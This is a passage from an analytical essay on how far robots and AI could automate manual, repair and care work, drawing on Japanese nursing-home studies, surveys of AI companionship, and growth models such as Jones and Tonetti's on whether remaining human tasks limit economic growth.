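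The shortage of data makes this worse. Language models learned from text that people had already put on the internet, but nobody had been recording the forces in their fingertips. *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump In Robot Chore* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Figure is spending a billion dollars over a year to pay people to film themselves doing chores. The jump from 9 to 56 percent suggests that such data helps a lot. But folding towels and making beds need little delicate touch, so the improvement doesn't resolve the problem Brooks raised.

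DeepMind's earlier results fit his argument better. In July, a humanoid with five-fingered hands succeeded in 92 percent of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36 percent of attempts to screw one in, according to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. A person screwing in a bulb feels for the point where the thread catches. The robot tied a rubbish bag in 44 percent of attempts. The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* concludes from DeepMind's figures that the robots are still slow and clumsy at the most delicate tasks.

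The opposing view is that most work doesn't need a human hand. People who have lost an arm can farm, weld and do building work with a split hook, a pair of rigid fingers worked by a cable that gives almost no sense of touch. People with numbed fingertips fumble and grip too hard, but can still pick things up. A machine can carry a drill or welding torch on its wrist instead of holding it, and automatic screwdrivers already detect a crossed thread from the resistance the motor meets. Engineers can often redesign the tasks that do need touch. For example, guide pins can line up a connector as it goes in, and a technician can replace a whole pump and repair the old one on a bench.

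The prosthetic hook is the best evidence here. Because its wearer has a human brain, it shows that crude hands are sufficient given very good control, which robots don't yet have. So the two sides disagree less than they seem to. If AI becomes about as good as people at understanding a physical situation, poor hands would keep robots out of only a small part of manual work. If progress in control stalls, better hands won't help much. In either case, the work that would resist automation longest is done by feel, out of sight, on things that nobody can redesign. For example, car makers use many robots but still rely on people to route the floppy bundles of wire that run through a car.

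### New buildings, repairs and housework

**New building** is the least protected by the variety of its work, because builders can put pipes and cables where a machine can reach them. Much of the outdoor work is heavy and coarse, and operators already do it with machines, so automating it means replacing the driver rather than designing a new machine. Mining companies have run haul trucks without drivers for years. But digging and foundations are a small part of the cost of a house. Plumbing, wiring, heating and finishes cost far more, and the machines now used for that work do only single steps, such as marking out and sanding. Trained robots could take on more of these steps within a few years if the recent pace of progress holds. Small firms, scattered sites and subcontracting would then slow their adoption more than the variety of the work would, as they slowed prefabrication.

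**Repair in existing buildings** is where variety still protects workers most from automation. The job begins with finding out what is wrong, often behind a wall, and the parts may be sixty years old. Many steps can't be undone. A robot would also have to get into the crawl space with its tools. GPT-6 Astra is too large to run on board, so a robot using it would need a good connection even in a basement. We can learn little about any of this from robot tests, because none of the ten tasks that Artificial Analysis set was a repair, and neither were the chores in Figure's trial. The lack of tests is a sign that developers think the work is far off.

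AI could change repair without robots. Software can use a phone camera to diagnose a fault, then choose the part and explain the steps. A householder or a less experienced worker could then attempt jobs that used to need someone with twenty years in the trade. That would reduce the value of a plumber's tacit knowledge, though a person would still do the physical work.

**Housework** is in between. The tasks vary greatly, but most errors do little harm and the robot can try again. Speed matters little because a robot that belongs to one household is idle for most of the day. Suppose a $20,000 robot lasts five years, costs $1,000 a year to maintain and replaces one hour of a person's housework each day. It costs about $14 for each hour it saves, even if it takes three hours to do the same work. That is already less than many American cleaners charge. The obstacle is finishing the job without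 help. If a robot fails on nearly half the beds it tries to make, its owner has to check all of them.

A housework robot would first replace householders' unpaid work, and only later the jobs of cleaners, who mostly work in offices, hotels and hospitals. Those buildings have long corridors and many identical rooms, and the employers are large enough to keep a fleet of robots busy at night, so paid cleaning may be easier to automate than the housework shown in most demonstrations.

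## What keeps care work in human hands?

Care, like repair, leaves a robot little room for error, because a frail woman may break a hip if it drops her while moving her to her wheelchair. Much of the work isn't physical, though, and people may want some of it from another person even if a machine could do it just as well.

Looking after old people, sick people and small children involves roughly five kinds of work:

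| Part of care | Does it need a body? | Does it need skill with people? | Do people want a person for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting, washing, dressing, feeding | Yes | Some, and a lot with dementia | Often, for intimate tasks |
| Watching for falls, illness or danger | No, sensors can do much of it | Little | Seldom |
| Judging what to do | Seldom | Yes | Sometimes |
| Keeping company | Only for touch | Yes | Often |
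| Being answerable | No | Some | Usually |

One care worker does several of these things at once. An aide helping a man with dementia wash has to support his weight, notice a new bruise, decide whether to carry on when he objects, and chat to keep him calm. A machine that only held him up would leave most of the job to the aide.

### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

Japan has tried hardest to mechanize care work. Almost 30 percent of its people are 65 or older, and the government began subsidizing the development of care robots in 2013 and their purchase in 2015. The government's definition of a care robot covers any device that senses, decides and acts. A sensor that detects a resident getting out of bed and alerts the night staff can count as a robot, and such monitoring systems are the most common type.

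The most ambitious study of how care robots affect jobs is *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026), which uses a 2017 survey of 857 nursing homes. Of these homes, 26 percent had at least one robot. About 15 percent had monitoring systems, 8 percent had devices that help staff lift people, and 3 percent had robots for conversation or comfort.

A home might buy robots because it can't find staff, so simply comparing homes with and without robots could mislead. Eggleston and colleagues instead used differences in subsidies between Japan's prefectures. Each prefecture planned how many robots to subsidise, usually paying half the price, up to about $1,000 per robot. The plans ranged from none to slightly more than one robot per home. Homes bought more robots in prefectures that planned more subsidies. The researchers argue that these plans had little to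 do with local staffing, since prefectures with and without subsidies had similar labour markets.

On this evidence, adopting robots increased the number of care workers by 28 percent and the number of nurses by 39 percent. The whole increase was in temporary and part-time staff. Managers of homes with robots were also less likely to report trouble keeping workers.

The size of these effects is hard to believe. The average home had 42 care workers, so a 28 percent increase would mean hiring about 12 more people because of devices that the subsidy made $1,000 cheaper. The simple comparison shows only 3 to 8 percent more staff in homes with robots. The survey also counted people, not hours. A home that replaced one full-time carer with two part-timers would seem to have grown, and Eggleston and colleagues accept that total hours may not have changed. It is safer to conclude that the robots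 of 2017 did not lead to large job cuts.

Three of the same economists surveyed homes again in 2020 and 2022 and found a much smaller link. The average home had 7.7 monitoring robots in 2020, and doubling that number was associated with about 1.2 more carers or nurses, according to a research brief from the Cato Institute. Homes that added robots also lost fewer workers, used fewer restraints and had fewer cases of bed sores. But residents fell more often in homes with mobility robots, perhaps because the robots encouraged frail people to move more. Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2024) also report in *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* that staff shifted their effort towards "human touch" tasks as robots took over others. These are correlations, and well-run homes may both buy more robots and take better care of people.

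We can't learn much from either study about a machine that could do most of an aide's job. Each robot did only one thing. Homes also had little reason to dismiss anyone when the robots arrived, because they were struggling to fill vacancies, with about twice as many per applicant in care as in the Japanese economy overall.

### Why carers rejected the lifting robot

The anthropologist James Wright spent seven months in a Japanese care home that tried three robots: a lifting machine called Hug, a furry robotic seal called Paro and a small humanoid called Pepper. In *Relatives and Robots*, an interview for AAGE, an association of anthropologists who study ageing, he says staff had to clean, store, update and move the robots, which left less time for residents. Hundt (2024) recounts in *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?*, a review of Wright's book, that the robots were eventually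 returned.

Hug's failure is the most surprising, because lifting is the part of the job that hurts carers most. *Review of Wright, James. Robots Won’t Save Japan* (Marshall, 2023) reports that a resident who couldn't stand needed eight lifts a day, and that 86 percent of the staff had back pain. The carers disliked Hug perhaps more than the other two. They told Wright that they wanted to care with their own hands, and one said it was disrespectful to move a person "like a piece of luggage". They kept their records on iPads and welcomed robot vacuum cleaners, so they weren't hostile to technology in general.

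Nursing-home managers see lifting robots differently. When Eggleston and colleagues surveyed more than 700 of them in 2020, over 85 percent agreed that the machines reduced the physical burden on staff. Both accounts could be right, since a machine can reduce the strain on a carer's back and still take too long to fetch, or spoil a moment of contact that the carer values. Wright's evidence comes from a single home, but it may help explain why bed sensors spread further than lifting machines. Carers don't have to fetch a bed sensor or feel that it has taken over their relationship with a resident.

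Workers' preferences can keep a machine out even when customers would accept it. This barrier depends on a shortage of carers. A care home that struggles to recruit can't risk annoying its staff, but if office workers who had lost their jobs to AI were applying for care jobs, the home could insist that its staff use the machine.

### What newer robots can lift

In November 2026, researchers from Waseda University in Tokyo and several partners showed their humanoid robot AIREC moving a 15-kilogram dummy from a bed to a wheelchair without human help. 凤凰网's *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅，2030年还能换尿布，赛博养老有着落了？* (2026) reports that the researchers had loosely secured the dummy's wrists and knees to make it easier to handle, and that AIREC's shoulders are too weak to move a person of about 50 kilograms or more. The robot had practised in simulation and then replayed the movements without adjusting them. That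 can work with a dummy, but a frightened person may grab the bed rail halfway through, and the robot would then have to adjust.

Making a robot strong enough to lift a patient is the easier problem. A Japanese research robot called RIBA-II lifted a patient in a demonstration in 2011. This summer a Beijing company showed a two-armed prototype in a retirement community. The prototype can carry 90 kilograms, according to 北京日报's *人形机器人展“武艺” 护理机器人亮“绝活”* (2026), and it picked up a volunteer from a mock nursing bed and set him down on a chair. The company had previously tested it only in the laboratory.

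Reliability will probably take longer. Suppose 50 residents of a home each need eight lifts a day, 400 in total. A robot with the 96 percent success rate of the Mercedes trial would fail 16 times a day. If it dropped someone once in 10,000 lifts, the home would still have an accident every 25 days. At one in a million, the home would have one about every seven years. No trial of a care robot has yet been large enough to compare the robot's safety record with that of an exhausted aide on a night shift.

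Some homes already use robots that only keep people company. *How large is China's companion robot market?* (Li, Chen and Yu, 2026) describes machines in a Shenzhen nursing home that lead tai chi, recite poetry and play Chinese chess with residents. The article, published in the state-run Global Times, doesn't follow the residents long enough to show whether they lose interest. *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (ABC News, 2026) describes helpful and lifelike robots in private homes as "still mostly a pipe dream", although the couple it covers already has one.

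The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026) reports that older people mainly want help avoiding falls, while their carers want help moving people. Sensors may soon prevent some falls, but helping carers move people requires a strong, safe robot that doesn't yet exist.

### Will people always want people?

Experiments give some support to the common expectation that care will stay human because patients will insist on it. In 2019 the marketing researchers Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge reported that 40 percent of students signed up for a free stress assessment when a doctor was to carry it out. Only 26 percent did when a computer was to do it, although the researchers described the two as about equally accurate. In related experiments, people would also pay less for automated care. Much of the resistance came from a belief that a machine would overlook what was unusual about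 them, and it disappeared when the researchers presented the machine's advice as personalized. This preference could fade as people get used to machines that take their history into account.

In another experiment, Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak (2024) had people describe a difficult situation and then read a reply. Replies written by AI made them feel more heard than those written by people, but they felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI. So part of what they valued was that a person had taken the trouble to understand them, a preference that better machines might not remove. Neither experiment involved touch or a months-long relationship, so both are limited guides to care.

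Chatbot use is evidence against the claim that people will accept company only from people. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, which found that 68 percent had asked AI for advice and 33 percent had used it as a companion. But about 93 percent of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, and in most countries users were more likely to rate their AI companionship as medium than as high or low. Many young people seem to be adding AI to their friendships, although the survey can't rule out that some are replacing friends with it.

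For jobs, the more useful comparison is between a chatbot and a paid professional. An Ipsos survey of 3,800 Europeans aged 11 to 25 asked whom they found it easy to talk to about mental health and personal problems. Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* gives the results:

| Confidant | Found it easy (%) |
|---|---|
| Friends | 68 |
| Parents | 61 |
| AI chatbot | 51 |
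| Healthcare professionals | 49 |
| Psychologists | 37 |

Chatbots ranked well below friends and parents but above psychologists for how easy they are to talk to. This is evidence against the idea that a general love of human contact will protect paid work, because an aide or a therapist usually starts out as a stranger. But people can find a chatbot easy to talk to without preferring it, since it is cheap, available at any hour and unlikely to repeat what they say to their family. Among American adults who use AI for company, 59 percent would rather talk with friends or family, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*.

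People may also use AI companions that do them little good. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year, and The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reports that talking to chatbots did not make them less lonely. Gallup's respondents who used AI as a friend were lonelier than the rest, but lonely people may be more likely to seek out a chatbot. If AI turns out to be a poor substitute for human company, doctors and insurers would have a reason to keep paying for human visitors. It is less clear that they would do so, since governments have tolerated much loneliness among old people for decades.

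#### Preferences that fade and preferences that last

Elevator passengers wanted only a safe ride, so they stopped wanting operators once they trusted the elevator. Concert audiences, by contrast, pay for the performer. Musicians in the late 1920s encountered both preferences. Filmgoers enjoyed the orchestras that accompanied silent films, but they came for the film, and cinemas dismissed most of those orchestras within a few years of the arrival of recorded sound. People still bought tickets to hear musicians play live.

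Most physical care is closer to the cinema orchestra, because people mainly want the result. A man who needs help to use the toilet mainly wants to get there safely and without embarrassment. Some people would find a machine less embarrassing than a stranger, while others would find it humiliating. Eggleston and colleagues cite research in which nursing staff objected more strongly to robots that bathe, feed or comfort people than to robots that lift them. Family carers surveyed in Hungary were keen on robots for moving people and calling for help, but hesitant about using them for feeding and personal care. Both groups were judging machines that hardly exist, so experience could make them more or less willing to accept them.

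Keeping someone company is closer to the concert. A visit matters partly because the visitor could have been somewhere else. But an old woman probably most wants a visit from her daughter, and a paid companion is already a substitute for her.

Attitudes to machine company also differ by age. Almost half of young adults in six large economies expect romantic AI companions to make people happier over the next decade, compared with a quarter of those aged 55 and over, according to Dawn's *Survey finds generational gap in attitudes to AI romance* (2026). If today's young adults keep their views, resistance will weaken as they grow old, but they might become more sceptical with age, and one survey can't show which will happen. Either way, most of the people who will need care in the next twenty years are already over 55.

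### Who chooses, and what is the alternative?

The person who receives care often doesn't choose it. A toddler or someone with advanced dementia can't compare care providers, so relatives choose for them, within limits that a government or insurer sets by deciding what to pay for. A daughter may insist on human carers for her father if public insurance covers the bill, but accept a machine if she has to pay the difference herself.

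Japan's long-term care insurance shows how much the payer matters. The government fixes the price, so a home can't charge extra for more human attention. It also requires one carer or nurse for every three residents, but custodial homes average one for every 1.2. A typical home with 90 residents therefore employs about 75 of these workers but needs only 30 to comply. Many are part-timers, which exaggerates the difference, but the rule would still let a home with capable robots cut many jobs. These homes are non-profit by law and may prefer to spend any savings on their residents. Most American nursing homes are run for profit, so their owners would have more reason to keep the money.

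The experiments offered people a choice between a person and a machine, but for many families the realistic alternative to a machine is nobody. Japan's health ministry expects the country to be short of 570,000 care workers by 2040, and the Chinese news site ifeng.com reports that the care workforce grew by only 487 people in 2024. A woman who lives alone and gets one visit a day would probably accept a robot for the rest of the day, even if she would much rather have a person.

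How often families face that choice depends partly on policy. Japanese care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour in 2017, only 7 percent more than the average minimum wage. Wright argues that higher pay would relieve the shortage. Marshall adds that tax rules discourage married women from working more hours, and that only 213 foreigners passed the exam to become certified care workers in 2017, compared with 65,000 Japanese. Governments that hold down carers' pay and admit few foreigners make machines look more necessary than they are. These governments would save money if the machines worked, so they have little reason to change these policies.

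### Jobs or hours?

If AI and robots could do each task as well as a trained person and at no higher cost, watching residents would be automated first, since it needs no robot body and few people care who does it. Most lifting would follow, then much of the washing and dressing, though some residents would refuse. Software could make many of the judgements. A person would probably still decide whether to restrain someone or override a refusal, because families want somebody to answer for such decisions. But one nurse could make those decisions for many residents, so the need for accountability protects few jobs unless the law also sets a minimum number of staff.

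A rough calculation shows what this could do to employment. Suppose each resident of a nursing home now receives 150 minutes of staff time a day, divided as follows (the figures are invented):

| Part of the work | Minutes now | Minutes with capable machines |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting, washing, dressing, feeding | 80 | 20 |
| Watching | 20 | 0 |
| Records and laundry | 20 | 0 |
| Judging and talking to families | 10 | 10 |
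| Keeping company | 20 | 20 |
| **Total** | **150** | **50** |

A home with 100 residents would need about 10 eight-hour shifts a day instead of 31, so two-thirds of the jobs would go. The remaining jobs would still be recognisably care jobs, and possibly better ones. To keep all 31 shifts, the home would have to give each resident two hours of company a day instead of 20 minutes. Japanese staff put more effort into human contact when robots took over other tasks, but the change was small and the homes were short of workers. Whether to pay for six times as much company would be a political decision.

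Small homes would lose fewer jobs. In a home with 10 residents, the same machines would cut the work from 25 hours a day to about 8. But if someone must always be on the premises in case something goes wrong, the home still has to pay for 24 hours. That requirement would protect almost all the jobs, even though staff would have little to do for much of the night. The protection would be weaker if regulators and families accepted a remote operator who could send in a robot.

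Child care would probably change less. Small children are light, so lifting is a minor part of the work, and one adult watches, teaches, comforts and settles quarrels all at once. There is some evidence that babies need a live partner to learn from. In a 2003 experiment, the psychologist Patricia Kuhl and her colleagues found that American nine-month-olds learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds from a visiting speaker but not from recordings of the same speaker. Later work suggests that the partner must respond but need not be in the room, since two-year-olds can learn new words over a live video call. A robot that responded well might therefore teach a child to talk. Parents would still have to be willing to leave a baby alone with it, and a good safety record with dummies, or even with old people, may not persuade them.

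## How much would the remaining human work slow economic growth?

People would still do some work however capable robots became, such as caring for babies whose parents won't leave them with a robot, fixing pipes that no machine could reach, and approving wiring that only a licensed electrician may approve. Forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ enormously, partly because economists disagree about how much this remaining work would slow growth. The forecasts that Cunningham (2025) compared range from an extra 0.07 percentage points of growth a year, by Daron Acemoglu, to 18, by Korinek and Suh, in a scenario where AI learns to do everything.

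The case for slow growth rests on weak links, which are essential production tasks that improve slowly. The economist Michael Kremer developed the idea in his "O-ring" theory, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) concludes from this idea that growth depends less on how fast AI improves than on what else production needs.

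Computers are the main precedent. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that people now carry 100 million times as many transistors in their pockets as in the early 1970s. Yet average American income has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, and neither electricity nor the internet changed that rate for long. Jones adds that such inventions may have kept growth from slowing, in which case AI might only maintain that rate for a while longer.

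### What infinite productivity is worth

The most detailed version of the argument is by Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* Their production function has the same form as the earlier formula for kitchens, but covers every task in the economy:

$$Y=Z\left(\int_0^1 \alpha_i\,Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\,di\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}},\qquad Y_i=\psi_{ki}K_i+\psi_{\ell i}L_i$$

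$Y_i$ is the amount of task $i$ done, and $\alpha_i$ is its weight. Machines ($K_i$) and people ($L_i$) can each do the task, with productivities $\psi_{ki}$ and $\psi_{\ell i}$. $Z$ covers everything else that affects productivity. A machine can fully replace a person within a task, but because $\sigma$ is below one, doing more of one task is a poor substitute for doing another.

Now suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes. Call the output of those tasks $Y_\infty$ and the output of the rest $Y_0$:

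$$Y^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}=\alpha_\infty Y_\infty^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+\alpha_0 Y_0^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}$$

In competitive markets, each term's fraction of the sum equals that group's share of GDP. The exponent is negative, so the first term shrinks to zero as $Y_\infty$ grows. If those tasks made up a share $s$ of GDP, the sum falls to $1-s$ of its former value. Solving for $Y$ gives the factor by which output rises:

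$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

With $s$ at one half and $\sigma$ at 0.5, the formula gives 2, which was the limit on kitchens when cabinets became infinitely plentiful.

Software is about 2 percent of American GDP. With $\sigma$ at 0.3, Jones and Tonetti's preferred value, infinitely productive software would raise output by just 0.9 percent. They assume that cognitive work earns half of all labour income, or a third of GDP. Making it infinitely productive would multiply output by $1.5^{0.43}$, an increase of 19 percent (they round it down to 18). The table adds an economy in which AI does all but 5 percent of the work.

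| $\sigma$ | Software (2% of GDP) | Cognitive work (33%) | Everything but 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.005 times | 1.11 times | 2.1 times |
| 0.3 | 1.009 times | 1.19 times | 3.6 times |
| 0.5 | 1.02 times | 1.5 times | 20 times |
| 0.75 | 1.06 times | 3.4 times | 8,000 times |
| 1 | No limit | No limit | No limit |

The answer depends almost entirely on $\sigma$, which nobody has measured directly. Jones and Tonetti rely on estimates of how easily firms replace labour with capital, most of which put that elasticity between 0.3 and 0.7. They treat these estimates as an upper limit on $\sigma$, because firms can also respond by handing whole tasks to machines, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks themselves are. They also point out that information technology's share of business income fell from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, even as the amount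 of computing grew enormously. If other tasks had been easy to replace with computing, that share should have risen.

This is decent evidence that $\sigma$ is below one, but weak evidence that it is 0.3. With Kording and Marinescu's value of 0.6, automating cognitive work would raise output by 84 percent. Conversable Economist reports a calculation from Jones's latest article in which cognitive labour accounts for half of all inputs, yet automating it raises output by only 19 percent. That implies a lower $\sigma$, of about 0.2.

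### Seventy years of automation

As another input to their growth forecast, Jones and Tonetti estimate that the automated share of tasks in American private business rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did. At that pace, the human share would halve about every 40 years, falling from 19 percent in 2023 to just under 10 percent in the 2060s.

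They then split the growth of total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain:

$$\text{productivity growth}=b+s_K m$$

Here $m$ is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs, and $s_K$ is capital's share of income. The remainder, $b$, covers people's own improvement and everything else. For private business since 1950, $m$ was at least 3.6 percentage points a year, $s_K$ averaged 0.35 and $b$ was at most −0.1 points. Together, these values give the observed growth of about 1.2 percent a year. On these figures, people hardly improved at the tasks they kept, after Jones and Tonetti adjusted for better education.

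A firm switches to a machine when the machine and the worker cost the same, so in this model the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps getting better and the worker mostly doesn't. Jones and Tonetti estimate how much this mattered by supposing that machines kept improving after 1950 but took on no new tasks. The work machines already did would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, instead of reaching 42 percent. Further improvement would then have added almost nothing, and the economy would have lost at least 87 percent of its productivity growth.

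In the January 2026 version of their paper, Jones and Tonetti called their estimate of the automated share the key "weak link" in their results. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks in each sector that people could do in principle and that already existed in 1950. They then asked it to estimate how far machines had taken over each task in different years, and averaged the answers with equal weights. The method was rough in places. In the prompt for car manufacturing, for example, they told the model to consider "the fraction of farms" that had automated a task, a phrase presumably left over from the prompt for agriculture.

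The estimated rate of automation matters a great deal. If the true rate were half as high, the minimum for $m$ would drop from 3.6 points to 0.1, and $b$ could be as high as 1.1. The minimum share of productivity growth due to automation would then fall from 87 percent to less than 4 percent. Changing $\sigma$ has a milder effect. Freezing automation eliminates at least 57 percent of productivity growth when $\sigma$ is 0.1 and 134 percent when it is 0.5, which means that productivity would have fallen.

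### Two forecasts

In the forecasting model, part of each year's output pays for research. Research produces ideas, which improve machines quickly and people slowly, so machines take over more tasks. Output rises, and there is more to spend on research. Jones and Tonetti call this a flywheel, and they summarise its strength with a number that is roughly

$$\Phi\approx\frac{0.5+\frac{x}{1-\sigma}}{3}$$

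where $x$ is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, 0.5 is people's own improvement in percent a year, and 3 is the initial growth rate of total output. If $\Phi$ is above 1, each round of the flywheel is stronger than the last and growth eventually explodes. Below 1, growth settles at a steady rate.

**AI continues past patterns.** With $x$ at 1.7, $\Phi$ is about 0.95. Growth in income per person rises slowly, reaching only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed at 2 percent.

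**All machines improve like computers.** In the computer industry, machines improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. If that were true everywhere, $\Phi$ would be about 2. Growth would pass 6 percent a year by 2030 and approach 10 percent by 2040, and incomes in the model would become infinite shortly before 2060. In reality, something the model leaves out, such as land or energy, would have to limit growth before then.

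The second forecast starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2 percent, about twice the actual American rate, so its dates are better read as intervals than as calendar years. Growth would approach 10 percent about twenty years after all machines began to improve at the pace of computers, and would explode within forty years.

The estimates have also changed between versions. The estimated gain by 2060 if past patterns continue was 19 percent in January and 13 percent in March. Jones put it at 15 percent in May, when growth in the fast scenario had risen to 13 percent by 2040. These revisions are small compared with the difference between the two scenarios.

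The first forecast's $\Phi$ is so close to the threshold that raising $\sigma$ from 0.3 to 0.4 would push it to 1.1. But by Jones and Tonetti's rule of thumb, the explosion is still centuries away when $\Phi$ is barely above 1. How quickly machines take over human tasks matters much more for this century.

### Three endings

Long-run growth depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If they can do every task at a finite cost, rising wages eventually make it worthwhile to automate them all. Output then depends only on machines, which can build more machines, so growth explodes and all income goes to the owners of capital.

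If people always do some essential tasks, growth speeds up for a while and then falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year. This is an extreme case of the Baumol effect. Their examples of work likely to stay human for several decades include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Machine-made output eventually becomes so cheap that nearly all income goes to the people who do such work, in an economy far richer than today's.

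Jones and Tonetti's baseline lies between these two. In it, the share of tasks that people do keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, capital's share of income stays at a little over a third, and growth continues to accelerate.

If machines keep improving as they have in the past, the three endings will be indistinguishable for 75 years, so whether robots can ever learn the last 3 percent of tasks would make little difference in that time. If all machines improved as computers have, the endings would diverge before 2060, and explosive growth would depend on robots learning those last few tasks.

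### Where do the freed workers go?

The static formula assumes that the output of all other tasks stays the same, so it leaves out what the people who used to do the newly automated work could produce by moving to those tasks.

In the two-sector model of the Baumol effect, with a fifth of spending on services that never improve and $\sigma$ at 0.3, the limit on the gain in living standards was tenfold. The static formula gives only twofold for the same economy. The fivefold difference arises because workers leave the fast sector, so that five times as many people provide the slow services.

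A similar correction applies to cognitive work. Suppose that cognitive labour, physical labour and capital each account for a third of GDP. AI takes over the cognitive work, and all the office workers retrain for physical jobs such as electrician or carer, doubling the physical workforce. Even with no more equipment, output would rise by 48 percent instead of 19 percent. If investment eventually doubled the equipment too, output would reach 2.4 times its former level.

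That overestimates the office workers, many of whom would make poor electricians for at least the first few years. The objection also applies only to the static formula. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, people do move into the remaining tasks, and growth is still slow if past patterns continue.

The same correction weakens the argument in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) that human verification is the ultimate weak link, because the last 1 percent of essential oversight would prevent unlimited growth even if AI did the other 99 percent of the work. With $\sigma$ at 0.3, that oversight would keep output finite. But if labour were the only input besides AI and everyone could move into checking, the limit would be about 700 times today's output, and an economy could grow explosively for a long time before reaching it.

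### Redesigning around the scarce task

People also respond to a scarce task by finding ways to need less of it, as shippers did with containers. If manufacturers supplied pre-wired wall panels that cut an electrician's work on a house from 40 hours to 10 (invented figures), the same electricians could wire four times as many houses. If electricians instead became 0.5 percent faster each year, they would need 277 years to become four times as fast.

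Jones and Tonetti allow for new ways of doing a task. But ideas in their model improve all tasks according to a fixed pattern, and nobody can aim research at the task that is holding up the rest. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that people would have intense incentives to do that.

In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), Farboodi, Koh and Xia model machines that learn from the data they generate by working. When tasks are complements in this model, the tasks for which machines have least data hold back output, so investors put disproportionate amounts of capital into them and automation keeps spreading.

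The history of construction is the best evidence against this objection. Its relative prices rose for decades, which should have given inventors enough incentive, but many of the obstacles were permits, fragmented firms and small projects, which inventors can't remove. Directed research is more likely to help where the obstacle is technical, such as a robot hand that can't feel a screw thread.

Coey also criticises the assumption that either a person or a machine does each task. AI can make human work more productive without replacing it, for example by helping an apprentice diagnose a fault. The estimate that people themselves improve by 0.5 percent a year also has little support, since Jones and Tonetti chose it by introspection. If some work always stays human, changing that estimate to 2 percent would raise long-run growth to 2 percent, the rate Americans are used to.

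### Would past rates bind general-purpose AI?

Earlier machines, such as harvesters, each did one kind of task, so automating another required a new machine. An AI system that learns many tasks could spread faster. In July 2026, a post on the blog Bayesian Investor argued that AI gained this ability about a decade ago, too late to show up clearly in data that end between 2017 and 2023. The post predicts robots that match a typical worker at general labour by around 2030, and economic growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. It argues that once people are no longer the weak links, $\sigma$ will stop limiting growth in the way Jones and Tonetti describe, and shortages of things such as energy will limit it instead.

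The disagreement is mostly about dates, since Jones and Tonetti also predict explosive growth if machines can do everything. The blog supports its earlier date with the rapid growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete on a computer, and assumes that physical tasks will follow. Recent robot tests give that assumption some support, though they hardly cover repairs. Even a machine that works takes years to spread. Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which have still not finished replacing drivers more than twenty years after the Pentagon's research agency held a race for them in 2005.

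Coey suggests treating AI systems as digital workers, whose numbers grow with investment instead of population. That would remove the shortage of labour for anything done on a computer, and would probably speed up research. It wouldn't remove the shortage for physical work, such as unblocking drains, unless the digital workers also had bodies. Jones and Tonetti also lump all ideas together, so in their model AI can't speed up AI research in particular.

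The forecasts could also be wrong in the other direction. Besides private business as a whole, Jones and Tonetti measured five sectors: agriculture, computers, motor vehicles, retail and software. They didn't measure construction or care separately. The official definition of private business also leaves out government, non-profit organisations and households that employ people directly, so it excludes state schools and many American hospitals. Retail was the least automated of the five sectors, at about half of its tasks. The automated share in nursing or house repair could well be lower, and machines may be taking over the remaining tasks there much more slowly than 1.7 percent a year.

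Using an average rate for all tasks makes little difference at first, even when there is such a slow group. Suppose that 19 in every 100 tasks are still human, and that machines take over one half of them at 0.5 percent a year and the other half at 2.9 percent. After 40 years about 11 would be left, compared with 10 if all of them had gone at 1.7 percent. After 100 years about 6 would be left, compared with 3.5, and nearly all of those 6 would come from the slow group. For the next few decades, leaving out the slow group therefore affects the forecast of total growth less than the forecast of which work is left.

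### Other models, other assumptions

Jones and Tonetti built on a 2019 model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones that takes the pace of automation as given. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, growth can stay steady indefinitely. Growth could explode if AI fully automates both production and research. Later work has questioned whether an explosion requires full automation. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Davidson and colleagues (2026) find that growth could explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

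Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI can do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy and sheltering people, from supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality, which the economy could grow without expanding. In this model, all bottleneck work is eventually automated, because leaving any of it to a fixed number of people would hold back everything else. Output then grows as fast as computing does, but it doesn't explode, even when AI also does the research.

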